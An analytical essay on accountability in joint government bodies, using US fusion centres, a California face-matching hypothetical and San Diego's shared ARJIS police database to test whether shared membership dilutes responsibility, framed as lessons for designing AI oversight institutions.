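# Who answers for a shared body: fusion centres, joint authorities and the design of AI oversight

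## What a layered consortium is, and what it means to hold one accountable

A layered consortium is a joint body whose members come from different levels of government or hold different rights within it. A county sheriff, a state police force and a federal agency that share one database form a layered consortium. So do countries that own unequal shares of a research machine, and the agencies in an American fusion centre, a state or local office where several levels of government pool intelligence. Critics suspect that nobody answers for such bodies, because every member can blame another. This is plausible. If shared membership itself weakens accountability, governments should pool less. If the problem is another part of the design, such as a missing right of inspection, they can fix that part and keep pooling.

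AI has made this a current issue. The literature review *International AI Institutions* lists 49 proposals for new international AI bodies, leading AI companies plan a joint standards body, and 21 countries have called for international oversight. In July 2026, after the first United Nations dialogue on governing AI, Venturini and Meira's *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (2026) described a worldwide gap in which the same AI system gets close scrutiny in one country and hardly any in another.

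### The parts of a joint body

California has a common legal form for such bodies, the joint powers authority, which public agencies create by signing an agreement to exercise powers they share. The California Government Code's *Joint Powers Agreements* (2009) allows the members to include federal departments, the state, other states, counties, cities and other joint authorities, so one layered body can belong to another. The authority is legally separate from its members and has its own governing board, officers and treasury, according to the California State Treasurer's *Joint Exercise of Powers Agencies*. Yet the people who fill those posts usually come from the members' own boards and staffs. A county official may vote as a director of the authority while also working in an office that uses its services.

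An operator or host runs whatever the members share, such as a building, servers or a machine. Often one member does this for the rest. Users draw on it but need not be members, since an agency can have a login without a seat on the board. Funders pay for it, and a funder from a higher level of government can attach conditions to its money without having a vote. Outside inspectors (auditors, ombudsmen, legislative committees, courts) check the whole arrangement. Most of these roles fall under one chain of command in an ordinary city department, but in a layered consortium they may fall to six organisations, each with its own superiors.

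### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility, as used here, is the duty to do or prevent something, assigned before the event. Accountability is an actor's obligation to explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. An actor can easily have one of these without the others. For example, a county engineer may have the duty to test a system but never be questioned about it, while a city that had no involvement with the system has to pay for the damage.

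This meaning of accountability follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, which treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor may be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum may be a minister, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because otherwise the actor gives its account only as a courtesy. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish anyone but can report to a parliament that can.

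Much of what is called accountability does not meet this definition. A joint body that publishes its minutes online is being transparent, but it has not yet accounted to anybody. Consulting civil liberties groups before buying a system is participation, whereas accounting comes afterwards. Control is also different from accountability, because a funder may steer a body with money and orders without ever requiring it to explain itself.

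Bovens offers three standards for judging an accountability arrangement: whether elected representatives can control those who act for them, whether the arrangement curbs abuse of power, and whether officials learn from it. A body can do well on one and badly on another. He suggests that the European Union's independent agencies fared better at curbing abuse than at democratic control, because judges, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office increasingly watched them while their link to elected bodies stayed very indirect. Layered bodies can have the same imbalance. They can also have too many forums, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

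### The problem of many hands

The forum faces its own difficulty, which the American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to tell which of them is to blame, and therefore hard to hold anyone to account.

Thompson thinks it is still possible to hold individuals responsible. He counts people as responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. This differs from the definition above, which reserves the word for duties assigned beforehand. *Designing Responsibility* (2017) examines the usual excuses. If an official could be excused because someone else would have done the same, every colleague could use the same excuse and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance does not excuse an executive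 who should have expected mistakes of that kind. Describing the failure more narrowly also often makes it easier to identify who was responsible. It is hard to find one person who caused the environmental harm of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but much easier to find people who neglected the usual precautions in drilling the well.

The hardest cases are those in which different people hold the knowledge and the power. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson observes that people who knew of a defect in an organisation may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known. Oversight of drilling in the Gulf was split between several agencies, none with overall authority, and he thinks this "probably contributed to the disaster". But the main regulator also had the job of promoting drilling and had long been plagued by corruption,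 so an agency acting alone could have failed for the same reasons.

Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can deal with the problem of many hands, most of which are hard to apply to a layered body. The forum can hold the person at the top responsible, but a consortium often has no top, since a federal agency does not report to a county. It can hold the organisation itself to account, which works if the joint body is a legal person with its own money. It can judge each individual by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the fairest approach and which requires records of who did what. Or it can pick any member and make that member answer for all. Bovens finds this morally crude when the members are individual officials. The objection seems weaker between organisations, and the law does something similar through joint and several liability, which lets the injured party claim the whole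 sum from any one of those responsible, who then settle shares among themselves.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees prove that there is a limit to how far better decision rules can remove the problem. They count someone as morally responsible for a feature of an outcome if that person is capable of choosing, contributed causally to that feature, and had an option less likely to contribute. A "void" arises when several people's actions produce something for which none of them is responsible. "Fragmentation" arises when the people responsible are responsible for different features of the result. They show that any procedure ruling out both must have a dictator, one person able to force any outcome, so a body that really shares power must allow for one or the other. They would accept fragmentation to avoid voids. That seems right for joint bodies, where it is acceptable for the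 county to answer for the software settings and the federal agency for the arrest. The theorem concerns what can happen under idealised rules and doesn't measure how often it happens.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a void. Suppose three board members vote separately on whether a system is accurate, lawful and affordable, and each rejects a different point. Every point passes by two votes to one, and the board buys a system that all three opposed. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a pay cut decided in this way, which leaves employees who feel wronged and can find no person to blame. Philip Pettit treats such cases as voids, but Braham and van Hees do not, because any member could have voted tactically to block the purchase. On their view, the members of a joint board cannot use the voting procedure as an excuse.

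### The case for pooling, and the case against

By pooling resources, small police forces can share a forensic laboratory that none could afford alone, and small countries can jointly build a particle accelerator. Pooling also brings together expertise that no single member has. It can widen consent by giving those who must live with a decision a seat on the body that makes it. Papadopoulos (2023), in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, grants that collaboration has undeniable practical advantages when the causes of a problem are uncertain and interests conflict. Members can also monitor one another with inside knowledge that few auditors have. Thompson's own remedy for the problem of many hands is, as he admits with some irony, to add more hands, provided that their only task is oversight and they have no conflicting interests. For oil drilling, he favours a citizens' council alongside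 the official regulator.

Papadopoulos argues instead that members' accountability to each other is no substitute for accountability to the public and may even damage it. Partners who depend on one another have reasons to keep their disputes private. They may do the real bargaining behind closed doors and hold open meetings for show, so that outsiders cannot tell how much each participant contributed. Sharing a task may also make people less careful, a concern psychologists have tested in the laboratory. Papadopoulos writes flatly that "responsibility is diluted" in the European Union's networks of national agencies. But he attributes this largely to outsiders' difficulty in getting information, which is greater when several levels of government are involved. If that is the only cause, a strong right of inspection might solve the problem without changing the membership.

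### A test for dilution

A claim of dilution should be testable against evidence, so "dilution" here means a failure that no one both had the power to prevent and can be made to answer for. The test uses a narrow description of the failure and two lists. The power list includes everyone who had the authority to prevent the failure and either knew of the danger or had good reason to look for it. The answer list includes everyone whom some forum can question, judge and subject to consequences for the failure. If no one is on both lists, the failure is a case of dilution. A member that must pay compensation for a failure it could not have prevented is only on the answer list, so compensation alone does not rule out dilution.

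Joint bodies also fail for reasons that would make a single agency fail. If the mission is vague, the forum can summon the actor but has no standard by which to call the conduct wrong. Secrecy deprives the forum of the information it needs to judge. Lack of money leaves an official with a duty and no staff to carry it out, and the inquiry then moves to whoever set the budget. A rough check is to imagine one agency with the same mandate, secrecy and budget. If it would have failed in the same way, layered membership is probably not the cause. The causes do mix, however. Members who disagree about a body's purpose may agree on a vague mission because it is the only text they will all sign, in which case the layered membership caused the vagueness.

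Idle forums complicate the test further. Papadopoulos notes that forums often neglect their monitoring because they lack time, attention or information. An actor whom a committee could summon but never does is still, strictly, on the answer list, though after twenty years without a summons one may doubt whether the actor belongs there.

### An invented case: the wrong match

Imagine that a regional board in California, set up by one county and nine cities, owns a face-matching system. The county runs the system, and a federal agency, which is not a member, has a login. A federal agent uploads a blurred photograph, the system returns the name of a bus driver, and agents arrest the driver, who was at work at the time of the crime.

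Three bodies could have prevented this. The federal agency could have checked the driver's shifts, the county could have set the software to reject blurred images, and the board could have forbidden arrests based on a match alone and cut off users who broke the rule. The county answers to its voters and to the board, and the board answers to the councils that appoint its directors. None of them can summon the federal agency, which answers to its own superiors, to Congress and to the federal courts.

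The driver will also want compensation. The California Government Code's *Tort Liability Under Agreements Between Public Entities* (2010) makes public bodies that enter a joint agreement jointly and severally liable for injury from negligent or wrongful acts in carrying it out. The state legislature added the rule, § 895.2, in 1963, and it was still in the code in 2026. If a court finds the county negligent and awards $1 million, the driver can collect all of it from one city. That city can then recover $100,000 from each of the other nine members, because the default is equal shares. A small city therefore pays as much as the county that chose the settings, unless the agreement provides otherwise. Justice Doi Todd, writing for a California appeal court, held, however, that members do not owe a joint authority's contractual debts where the agreement rules this out. The chapter does not settle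 whether a federal agency counts as one of its "public entities", and a claimant can sue the United States only where Congress has consented.

In the case so far, many parties are involved, but accountability is not diluted, because the county had the power to prevent the arrest and both the board and a court can hold it to account.

In a second version of the case, the photograph is clear and the county's settings are sound. The agreement lets the federal agency search without the board or the county seeing what it does, and gives neither of them a way to suspend the agency's access. The agency's inspector has no authority over a system the agency does not own, and the courts find the agency immune. This is dilution, because only the agency could have prevented the arrest and no forum can make it answer. The driver may get nothing from the cities either, since the Californian rule only spreads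 liability that another law has imposed. The owner, the operator and the user are the same as before; only the rights of inspection, suspension and redress have changed.

### Five questions for any joint body

Filling in the two lists for a real body takes five questions.

1. Who belongs, and with what vote? A seat without a vote gives a member information but little power, and a veto can leave every other member unable to correct a fault.
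2. Who runs it? The operator often learns of a defect first, and may need the board's permission to do anything about it.
3. Who can inspect it? What matters is whether inspectors can see the records of every member and user without asking leave.
4. Who can stop or correct it? Suspending a user tonight is a different power from voting on next year's budget.
5. Who answers to the injured? A person whom the body has harmed needs a court or complaints office that can reach whichever member or user did the harm.

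## American fusion centres: run by states, supported by Washington

The United States had more than 40 fusion centres by January 2008 and 80 by 2022. States and big cities set most of them up in the decade after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Before the attacks, foreign intelligence agencies had watched for threats overseas while domestic agencies waited for signs of terrorists at home, and neither caught the plot. The Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers*, a 2008 briefing for Congress, explains that the centres are meant to draw on the country's 800,000 or so police officers, who know their own districts and may notice something odd before any federal agency does. In Torrance, California, a petrol station robber dropped a phone, and local police used it to uncover a group planning a series of attacks. In theory, police who share an office with people who can see federal intelligence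 should recognise more such clues.

In 2007 Congress defined a fusion centre in law as a collaboration in which two or more agencies combine resources, expertise or information to better detect, prevent, investigate and respond to criminal and terrorist activity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites this definition in *Information Sharing* (2013). The definition leaves open who should run a centre and answer for it. It also covers ordinary crime, so a centre that spends most of its time on drugs and burglary still meets it.

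### Who owns, staffs and pays for the centres

States and localities own and operate the centres. State and local police supply most of the staff, who work alongside emergency managers, public health officials, the National Guard and some private companies. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the 2001 attacks, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also post people there.

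The network cost about $322 million to run in 2016, according to *Advancing the Homeland Security Information Sharing Environment* (2017), a review by the House Homeland Security Committee's majority staff. States paid about 35% and localities 25%. Homeland Security grants covered 19%, and 16% was direct federal spending, such as the salaries of federal staff at the centres.

The federal government pays grant money to an agency in each state, which decides how much a centre gets. The committee's staff pointed out that a state could give its centre $1 and still meet the federal condition. In 34 of the 56 states and territories, this agency is part of the emergency management department, but almost all the centres belong to police bodies. The staff found that a centre's success in getting money often depended on personal relationships.

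Each centre also has two chains of command. A state police captain who directs a centre answers to superiors in the state. The Homeland Security intelligence officer who works there answers to a regional director in the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. The captain can complain about the officer's work but cannot dismiss the officer, and the regional director has no authority over the captain.

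### How a report reaches Washington

Suppose a security guard at a shopping centre sees a man photographing a loading bay and tells the police. The police send a suspicious activity report to the fusion centre, where an analyst decides whether it meets the standard for sharing. If it does, the centre uploads it to a federal system, such as the FBI's eGuardian, and the FBI decides whether to investigate. Police and the public filed about 100,000 of these reports through the national scheme between 2010 and 2017. According to *Ending Fusion Center Abuses*, published in December 2022 by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, only 2.3% of them helped an FBI investigation or involved someone on the terrorist watch list.

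In 1980 the Justice Department restricted what police could put into shared intelligence systems that received federal money. Police could hold information about a person only if they had reasonable suspicion that the person was involved in a crime. They could not record anyone's political or religious views unless these related directly to a crime, and they had to delete records after five years.

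After 2001 federal officials wanted more tips than this rule allowed. The Justice Department tried to loosen it in 2008 but gave up when civil rights groups and associations of police intelligence officials objected. Meanwhile, federal officials built new systems with a lower standard, and several police forces and fusion centre leaders refused to take part. To win them over, the official in charge changed the wording to something very close to "reasonable suspicion". According to the Brennan Center, Justice Department officials then quietly told police to interpret the new wording more loosely. Local members of the network had successfully defended the stricter rule for a while, so mutual monitoring between levels of government can evidently work, but the federal government, which had the money and the databases, eventually got its way.

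Homeland Security's own officers at the centres write a different kind of document, called a homeland intelligence report, from what the local police have learned. They send each draft to headquarters in Washington, where reviewers, including lawyers and privacy staff, decide whether to cancel it or publish it to other federal agencies.

### The Senate investigation of 2012

These drafts were the main evidence in the most thorough public investigation of the centres. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* in October 2012, after two years of work by staff of both parties. The staff examined what Homeland Security officers at the centres wrote from April 2009 to April 2010. They interviewed dozens of officials, surveyed centres across the country and read more than 80,000 pages of reports, emails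 and audits. They did five case studies of how centres had spent federal grants.

The officers filed 610 draft reports in those 13 months, and the department never published 188 of them. Some contained nothing useful, and others risked breaking privacy law. Security Magazine noted at the time that one centre had written about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. Of the 386 unclassified reports the department published, the staff judged that only 94 had some connection to terrorism. They found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop a plot.

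The 188 cancelled drafts are partly a sign that the review worked, since the department caught them before other agencies could use them. But its officials did not punish the authors, even those who repeatedly broke the rules. Shared membership does not explain this failure of accountability. The authors were federal employees in the same department as the reviewers who rejected their drafts, so the department could have disciplined the authors without any state's permission.

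The investigation also found that Homeland Security could not say how much federal money had gone to the centres. Its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Purchases in the case studies included dozens of flat-screen televisions, hidden "shirt button" cameras and sport utility vehicles that a centre then gave away to other agencies. The split between federal and state government did contribute to this problem, because the department paid the states, which often failed to record spending on fusion centres separately from other programmes. In 2017 the department's inspector general found that the department still could not accurately track the money. A single department can also lose track of its spending, but here the cause was a particular step in the grant process. The federal government could require states to report each centre's spending without changing who belongs to the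 network.

### The defence of the centres

Homeland Security replied that the investigation was outdated and inaccurate, and that it overlooked how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. The last complaint has some merit, because the staff had studied what federal officers at the centres sent to Washington, which shows little about whether a centre helped a city's detectives. The sample also ended in April 2010, more than two years before publication. Tom Coburn, the Republican senator who launched the inquiry, went beyond that evidence when he said the centres had not produced "one piece of actionable intelligence in nine years", as Johnson (2012) reported for the broadcaster NPR. Still, the staff had also looked for successes outside the 13-month sample, and the department could not give them one clear example of a centre's intelligence helping to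 disrupt a terrorist plot.

Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, described how the subcommittee's parent committee, the Senate Homeland Security Committee, denounced the report within days and credited the centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". This disagreement within the Senate must have made it easier for the department to carry on as before.

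The House of Representatives gave a more favourable assessment. Its Homeland Security Committee reviewed the centres in 2013 and again in 2017. For the second review, staff visited ten centres, met people from five others and surveyed 78, of which 68 replied. They found that the network had matured significantly since 2013. Centres were collaborating more with each other, working with fire and medical services, and helping one another during major incidents.

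It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because most of the evidence came from the centres themselves. Homeland Security assesses the network every year, but in 2016 it began to use performance measures that a group of fusion centre directors had developed. The Brennan Center adds that the department's audits rely on what the centres report about themselves, and that the first stated goal of the annual assessment is to communicate the centres' value. Outsiders have sometimes disputed a centre's account. When one in California said it had helped to arrest a man who was threatening to attack a shopping mall, a spokesperson for the San Jose police publicly contradicted it. The centre's director later said it was "really hard" to connect a particular report to an arrest.

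The warnings before 6 January 2021 make a better case for the centres. The centres reportedly alerted federal law enforcement to social media posts suggesting that far-right militants were preparing for violence at the US Capitol. Leaders of the FBI and Homeland Security did not act on these warnings, or on similar ones from lawmakers, technology companies and terrorism researchers. The Brennan Center, a critic of the centres, accepts that they got the intelligence right. It suggests that federal officials may have become used to ignoring the centres' reports because so many were poor, or that bias kept them from seeing the threat. In either case, the people who failed to act worked for the FBI and Homeland Security, and each agency could have acted alone.

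### Who inspects them

The Brennan Center's main complaint is that "no federal entity accepts responsibility for overseeing" fusion centres. No single law set up the national network or defined its mission, and the public can find out little about what a centre does or who works there. Homeland Security supports the centres with money, staff and access to intelligence. Its audits check whether the centres have adopted the right policies, but don't examine their intelligence reports to see whether they followed those policies. Most of what the public knows about abuses has come from leaks, journalists and open records requests.

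The centres do have some oversight. Two committees of Congress, GAO and the department's inspector general have investigated them, and a state legislature can cut its own centre's budget. But no body has a standing duty to inspect the whole network, and this gap matters most when several centres or agencies contribute to the same mistake.

During the protests of 2020, fusion centres spread several unreliable warnings. After police officers killed George Floyd, Minnesota's centre received an FBI report in which a source warned of a possible car bomb attack on the National Guard. The centre removed an analyst's doubts about the source and passed the warning on as if the threat were definite. No attack took place. Maine's centre sent police a federal alert, based on a far-right social media account, about piles of bricks that protesters were supposedly placing around the country. In the western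 states, false warnings that anti-fascists were starting wildfires spread through the network even though some people inside it tried to debunk them.

The first of these mistakes is easy to trace, because someone in Minnesota edited the text, and that person answers to a supervisor and a state government. Responsibility for the wildfire rumours is harder to assign. The same bulletin can appear in an FBI system, a regional system and Homeland Security's network, each with its own managers and tens of thousands of users. A centre that finds a mistake can correct its own report, but it cannot recall the copies. A single agency with a single database could at least delete the original and tell every user why.

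One centre leader defended the lack of checking by saying that if staff had to verify everything independently, they "would be sharing almost no information". This is probably true. Sharing unchecked reports would be a reasonable policy if each one carried a clear warning that it was unverified, but the Minnesota centre did the reverse.

The network's worst known security failure also involved a shared supplier. In 2020 hackers exploited a weakness at a company that worked for fusion centres and took 269 gigabytes of files from 251 police agencies, the FBI, Homeland Security and the National Guard. The files covered 24 years and included personal information about 700,000 police officers and about witnesses, victims and suspects. The federal government does not vet such contractors. Most of the agencies whose files leaked presumably had no say in the company's security, and the people named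 in the files had none. But whoever hired the company could have demanded better protection, so someone identifiable had the power to prevent the breach. An inspector with authority over every centre might have noticed in advance how many agencies depended on one supplier.

### San Francisco's ban and the regional centre

A shared service can also unintentionally weaken one member's rules. San Francisco's police have worked with the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the Bay Area's fusion centre, without a signed agreement setting out what it may do for them.

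In 2019 San Francisco banned its departments from using face recognition, or information obtained from it. The following year its police sent other agencies a bulletin with a picture of a suspect in a gun case. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in September 2020 that the regional fusion centre had run the picture through face recognition software and sent back a possible match. The ban does not cover the centre, which is not a city department. The ordinance also excuses a department that receives such a result without asking for it, as long as it records this in its annual report.

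The city's elected supervisors can question their police chief about a case like this, but they cannot question the centre's analysts in the same way. Perhaps nobody broke a rule, yet the police received the result of a search that the city had forbidden them to run. A short written agreement could have barred the centre from running face searches on San Francisco's bulletins and required it to keep a log that the city could inspect. The city and the centre could have signed one without changing the centre's membership.

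### Was it the layers or the mission?

Many centres began with a mission limited to terrorism, but it soon grew to cover "all crimes" and then "all hazards", which includes floods and epidemics. In a 2017 survey, 94% of centres listed counterterrorism among their top five priorities, but only 16% of their analysts specialised in it. Many centres' mission statements don't mention terrorism.

The fusion centre in Austin, Texas, wrote intelligence reports on a meditation circle and on candlelight vigils for people killed by police. Its "all hazards" mission gives an overseer little basis for calling this improper, but a state police unit with the same mission would have caused the same problem. The Brennan Center itself notes that the FBI, Homeland Security and ordinary police departments have also targeted protesters. Shared membership is therefore a poor explanation for the surveillance of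 protests, although it means more agencies receive the results.

The centres' membership may help explain their mission. According to the Brennan Center, the centres widened their work to attract agencies that saw too little terrorism in their areas to justify joining. They took on "all hazards" as they recruited fire services, health departments and private companies. The House Homeland Security Committee's staff said instead that the centres took an interest in crime because early signs of terrorism often include ordinary offences. Both accounts could be right, but the need for recruits explains the move into all hazards better than the interest in crime, since state police intelligence units had worked on crime long before 2001 and Congress included it in its 2007 definition of a fusion centre.

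Private members brought another problem. In Oregon, activists opposing a gas pipeline and export terminal alleged in a lawsuit that the state's fusion centre had worked closely with a task force that included a sheriff's unit funded entirely by the company behind the project. If the allegation is true, the conflict of interest came from letting a company pay for police work, and it would have been just as bad without a fusion centre's involvement.

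Most of these failures do not meet the test for dilution, because somebody had the power to prevent them and some forum could have called that person to account. The false warnings that kept circulating come closest. Each agency could stop its own staff from repeating a false warning, but nobody had the authority to withdraw it everywhere.

### A comparison: task forces with one lead agency

The FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces are a rough comparison. They also bring federal, state and local officers together to work on terrorism, but the FBI funds and manages them, so it is clear which agency is in charge. If the main problem with fusion centres were that several levels of government are involved and none clearly leads, the task forces should be much easier to hold to account.

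Failures can be easier to trace when a joint body has one lead agency, as the FBI's terrorism task forces do. In 2011 the Russian government warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother two years later. An agent on the Boston task force looked into the warning, found no link to terrorism and closed the case. Boston's police commissioner told Congress in 2013 that his department had never heard about the warning, even though it had officers on the task force. So having one lead agency did not guarantee that information reached the local members. But four federal inspectors general were able to reconstruct what had happened, and their 2014 summary identified steps the agent could have taken but did not. The January 2021 warnings, which passed between many centres and two federal agencies, are much harder to trace in this way.

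The task forces are also more secret than the fusion centres, whose budgets are at least partly public. When GAO compared five kinds of information-sharing body, it published no funding or staffing figures for the task forces because the FBI had classified them. It also had to leave out the names of the eight urban areas it had studied. With a clear chain of command, an overseer knows whom to summon, but that is of limited use to a city council without the security clearance to hear the answer.

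Local members can also be unsure whose rules apply, even when the FBI is in charge. San Francisco's police stopped taking part in the local task force in 2017, after years of argument over whether officers assigned to it should follow the city's limits on intelligence gathering or the FBI's looser ones.

GAO found 91 cases in which the five kinds of body overlapped in their analysis, for example by writing intelligence reports on the same subject for the same readers. Some overlap is useful, because one body can confirm what another has found. But the federal agencies did not hold any of the bodies accountable for coordinating with the others. Officials in the eight areas said that sharing offices and sitting on each other's governing boards helped reduce duplication.

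### Federal support and oversight in 2025 and 2026

Federal influence over the centres has depended heavily on money, but by 2017 funding for the two main grant programmes had fallen by 52% and 30% from 2008 levels. That year, three inspectors general warned that Homeland Security might lose influence over the network as a result.

Oversight inside the department has weakened since then. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which in 2013 had urged the centres to adopt rules comparable to those of 1980. In July 2025 the department planned to cut its Office of Intelligence and Analysis, the centres' main federal partner, from about 1,000 people to 275, but it paused the plan after police organisations objected.

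The department has meanwhile found other ways to send intelligence to local police, including a "Predictive Intelligence Unit" described in *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (Kelly, Aslam and Kenin, 2026). In July 2026, *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that hackers had breached the Homeland Security Information Network, which the centres use to exchange sensitive but unclassified material. The network had nearly 150,000 registered users in 2020.

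The sharpest dispute of 2026 is over the network's purpose. In September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence (NSPM-7), which gave the Joint Terrorism Task Forces a leading role. Patel (2026), in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, argues that a presidential order has turned the whole system of cooperation among federal, state and local police against the administration's political opponents. In July 2026 Sledge (2026), in *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa*, reported that local police had accused a legal assistance group, once a target of Senator Joseph McCarthy, of belonging to a vast anti-fascist conspiracy.

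If Patel is right, the danger in 2026 is that one powerful member directs the centres too much. A clear federal chain of command would make this worse, while state ownership gives the other members a way to refuse. States can forbid their police to help with particular federal operations, and by 2017 California had passed a law restricting cooperation. The House Homeland Security Committee's staff responded by recommending that the Department of Homeland Security reassess the value of posting its officers to centres in such states. A state can also stop paying for its centre. Maine's house of representatives voted to do this in 2021, but the state senate rejected the bill.

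## San Diego's shared police database and its federal users

Police in San Diego County share a database under a much more formal arrangement than the fusion centres have. It began as a joint powers authority, its committees have written voting rules, and the federal agencies that search it sign contracts and pay fees. In January 2026 Lesa Heebner, then chair of its governing board, said "we don't know" whether every user was obeying California's limits on helping immigration enforcement, even though this formality should make the database easier to hold to account. Solis (2026) reported her remark for the local public broadcaster KPBS in *SANDAG board questions Border Patrol access to local law enforcement data*.

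### A police database inside a planning agency

The Automated Regional Justice Information System (ARJIS) lets an officer in one city see what officers in another have recorded. Every law enforcement agency in the county contributes traffic citations, arrest records, notes of street interviews, a census of the local jails and some driving licence records. Its director, Anthony Ray, gave the board the example of a sheriff's deputy in Vista who is looking for someone. The deputy can leave a notice in the system, and an officer in El Cajon who later runs that person's name gets an immediate alert. With separate databases, the deputy would have to phone every police force in the county.

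Local governments created ARJIS as a joint powers authority in December 1980, according to North Coast Current's *Former Escondido Police Chief Steps in as Temporary ARJIS Leader*. Some people feared a "Big Brother" even before it opened, the human rights advocate Pedro Rios recalled in the CalMatters opinion piece *For years, the San Diego region has given Border Patrol access*. For its first 24 years, each member agency had a seat on the board. In 2004, to save on administration, ARJIS became part of the San Diego Association of Governments (SANDAG), through which the county and its 18 cities plan transport and housing. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016), a law article on how American police acquire surveillance equipment, describes SANDAG as an agency that few residents have heard of. Almost nobody attends SANDAG's meetings, although they are open to the public.

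Members of the shared database have different rights. When the port's harbour police renewed their membership, the San Diego Unified Port District's *Resolution 2016-143* (2016) distinguished "contributing" agencies, which supply data, from "participating" ones. The port also had to protect SANDAG against claims by port employees, such as claims for workplace injuries. The resolution mentions no similar promise about claims from residents whom a search might harm.

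Federal agencies can buy access to ARJIS. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, has had access since at least 2006, and Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), also pays for it. KPBS's *How a SANDAG database might be aiding Trump’s deportation campaign* (2026) put the immigration agencies' fees at roughly $200,000 a year. NAVSUP's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole Source Contract*, from the US Navy's supply command, announces a renewal for another federal customer, a military prison that has used ARJIS to look up criminal records since 1990.

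### From a resident to the people who grant access

A resident of Imperial Beach, a small city on the Mexican border, who wants to stop CBP from searching the database can vote for the city council, which appoints one of its members to SANDAG's board. That member and the directors from Chula Vista, National City and Coronado together choose one person for the board's Public Safety Committee, which deals with ARJIS. In February 2026, SANDAG's *Public Safety Committee* page listed a Chula Vista councillor as the four cities' representative, and nobody in Imperial Beach can vote for that councillor.

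The committee has 12 votes. SANDAG's *Board Policy No. 002* gives six to elected members of the board and six to the public safety agencies: two for the police chiefs as a group, and one each for the sheriff, the district attorney, the San Diego city police and the fire and ambulance services. The sheriff and the district attorney are also elected directly by the county's voters. CBP takes turns with two other federal agencies in a non-voting seat. It held the seat in February 2026, so its local director of field operations could speak whenever the committee discussed his agency's access.

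The police chiefs, the sheriff and the district attorney also have their own committee, which reports to the Public Safety Committee. SANDAG's web page for the *Chiefs’/Sheriff’s Management Committee* describes it as approving ARJIS's yearly work programme and budget, but SANDAG's *Board Policy No. 026* lets it only recommend them. The web page may be closer to practice, because a 2014 SANDAG review found that the chiefs' committee had more authority than the committee it reported to.

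On paper, SANDAG's board decides who may search the database, because the bylaws give it all the association's powers, which it may delegate. But the Public Safety Committee can approve contracts of up to $500,000 by itself, unless they might raise questions of public policy or legal liability. Senior staff judge whether a contract does so, after consulting the heads of the two committees. Unelected staff can therefore largely decide whether a federal contract is a political matter. In June 2023 CBP paid $131,000 for its access. The contract passed as part of SANDAG's annual budget, and its rules did not require a separate public vote, according to KPBS's *SANDAG database puts immigrants at risk, advocates say* (2023).

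### How face recognition arrived

ARJIS acquired face recognition just as quietly. In 2007 the US Justice Department gave it $418,000 for research and testing of police technology. Its staff spent several years on the project, visiting suppliers and consulting the FBI and the California Department of Justice. Officers apparently first used the tool in the field in 2011. An officer used a tablet to photograph someone, and within 15 seconds the software showed up to ten possible matches from the county's booking photographs. If the officer confirmed one, the system looked up the person's identity and criminal history. Twenty-five agencies, including federal ones, were using the tool by 2013, and officers without one of the 178 tablets were emailing pictures to colleagues who had one.

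The Public Safety Committee discussed the tool in January 2013, at least a year after officers had started using it. The meeting was open, but the public did not learn about the tool until that November, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Center for Investigative Reporting revealed it. By then, ARJIS staff were considering running the software on fixed cameras in courts and public transport. SANDAG's directors were only vaguely aware of the tool. One director, county supervisor Ron Roberts, said that "it would have been impossible to know what was going on", because the information was buried in the budgets.

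At first no written policy governed the tool. The main limit was technical. The software searched only booking photographs, although ARJIS could have built it to search everyone with a California driving licence. A draft ARJIS policy, which EFF published in 2013, would have let police run pictures of people they had never met, including pictures from surveillance cameras and social media, for criminal investigations or intelligence gathering. In 2015 ARJIS adopted a much tighter policy, and Crump credits the publicity for this.

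The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016) reported that, under the new policy, at least 66 agencies had access to a database of 1.4 million mug shots and at least 28 of them ran searches. Officers needed reasonable suspicion and could use the tool only to identify people who were arrested, detained or incapacitated. Local elected officials had to approve the policy every year. But ARJIS left each agency to find and deal with deliberate misuse by its own officers, and at least one member, the Carlsbad police, reported no audits. In its contracts, the supplier also disclaimed any promise that the software was accurate.

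Crump blames the way federal money reaches the police. A grant can pay for new surveillance equipment without requiring anyone to tell elected politicians or write rules for its use. Her other two cases involve single city councils that also missed what was happening, which suggests that the joint structure was not the main reason SANDAG's directors didn't know. Seattle's council approved a police drone without realising it, and one councillor learned that the city owned drones only when they appeared on a committee table. Oakland's councillors spent two minutes reviewing a plan to link up the city's surveillance systems.

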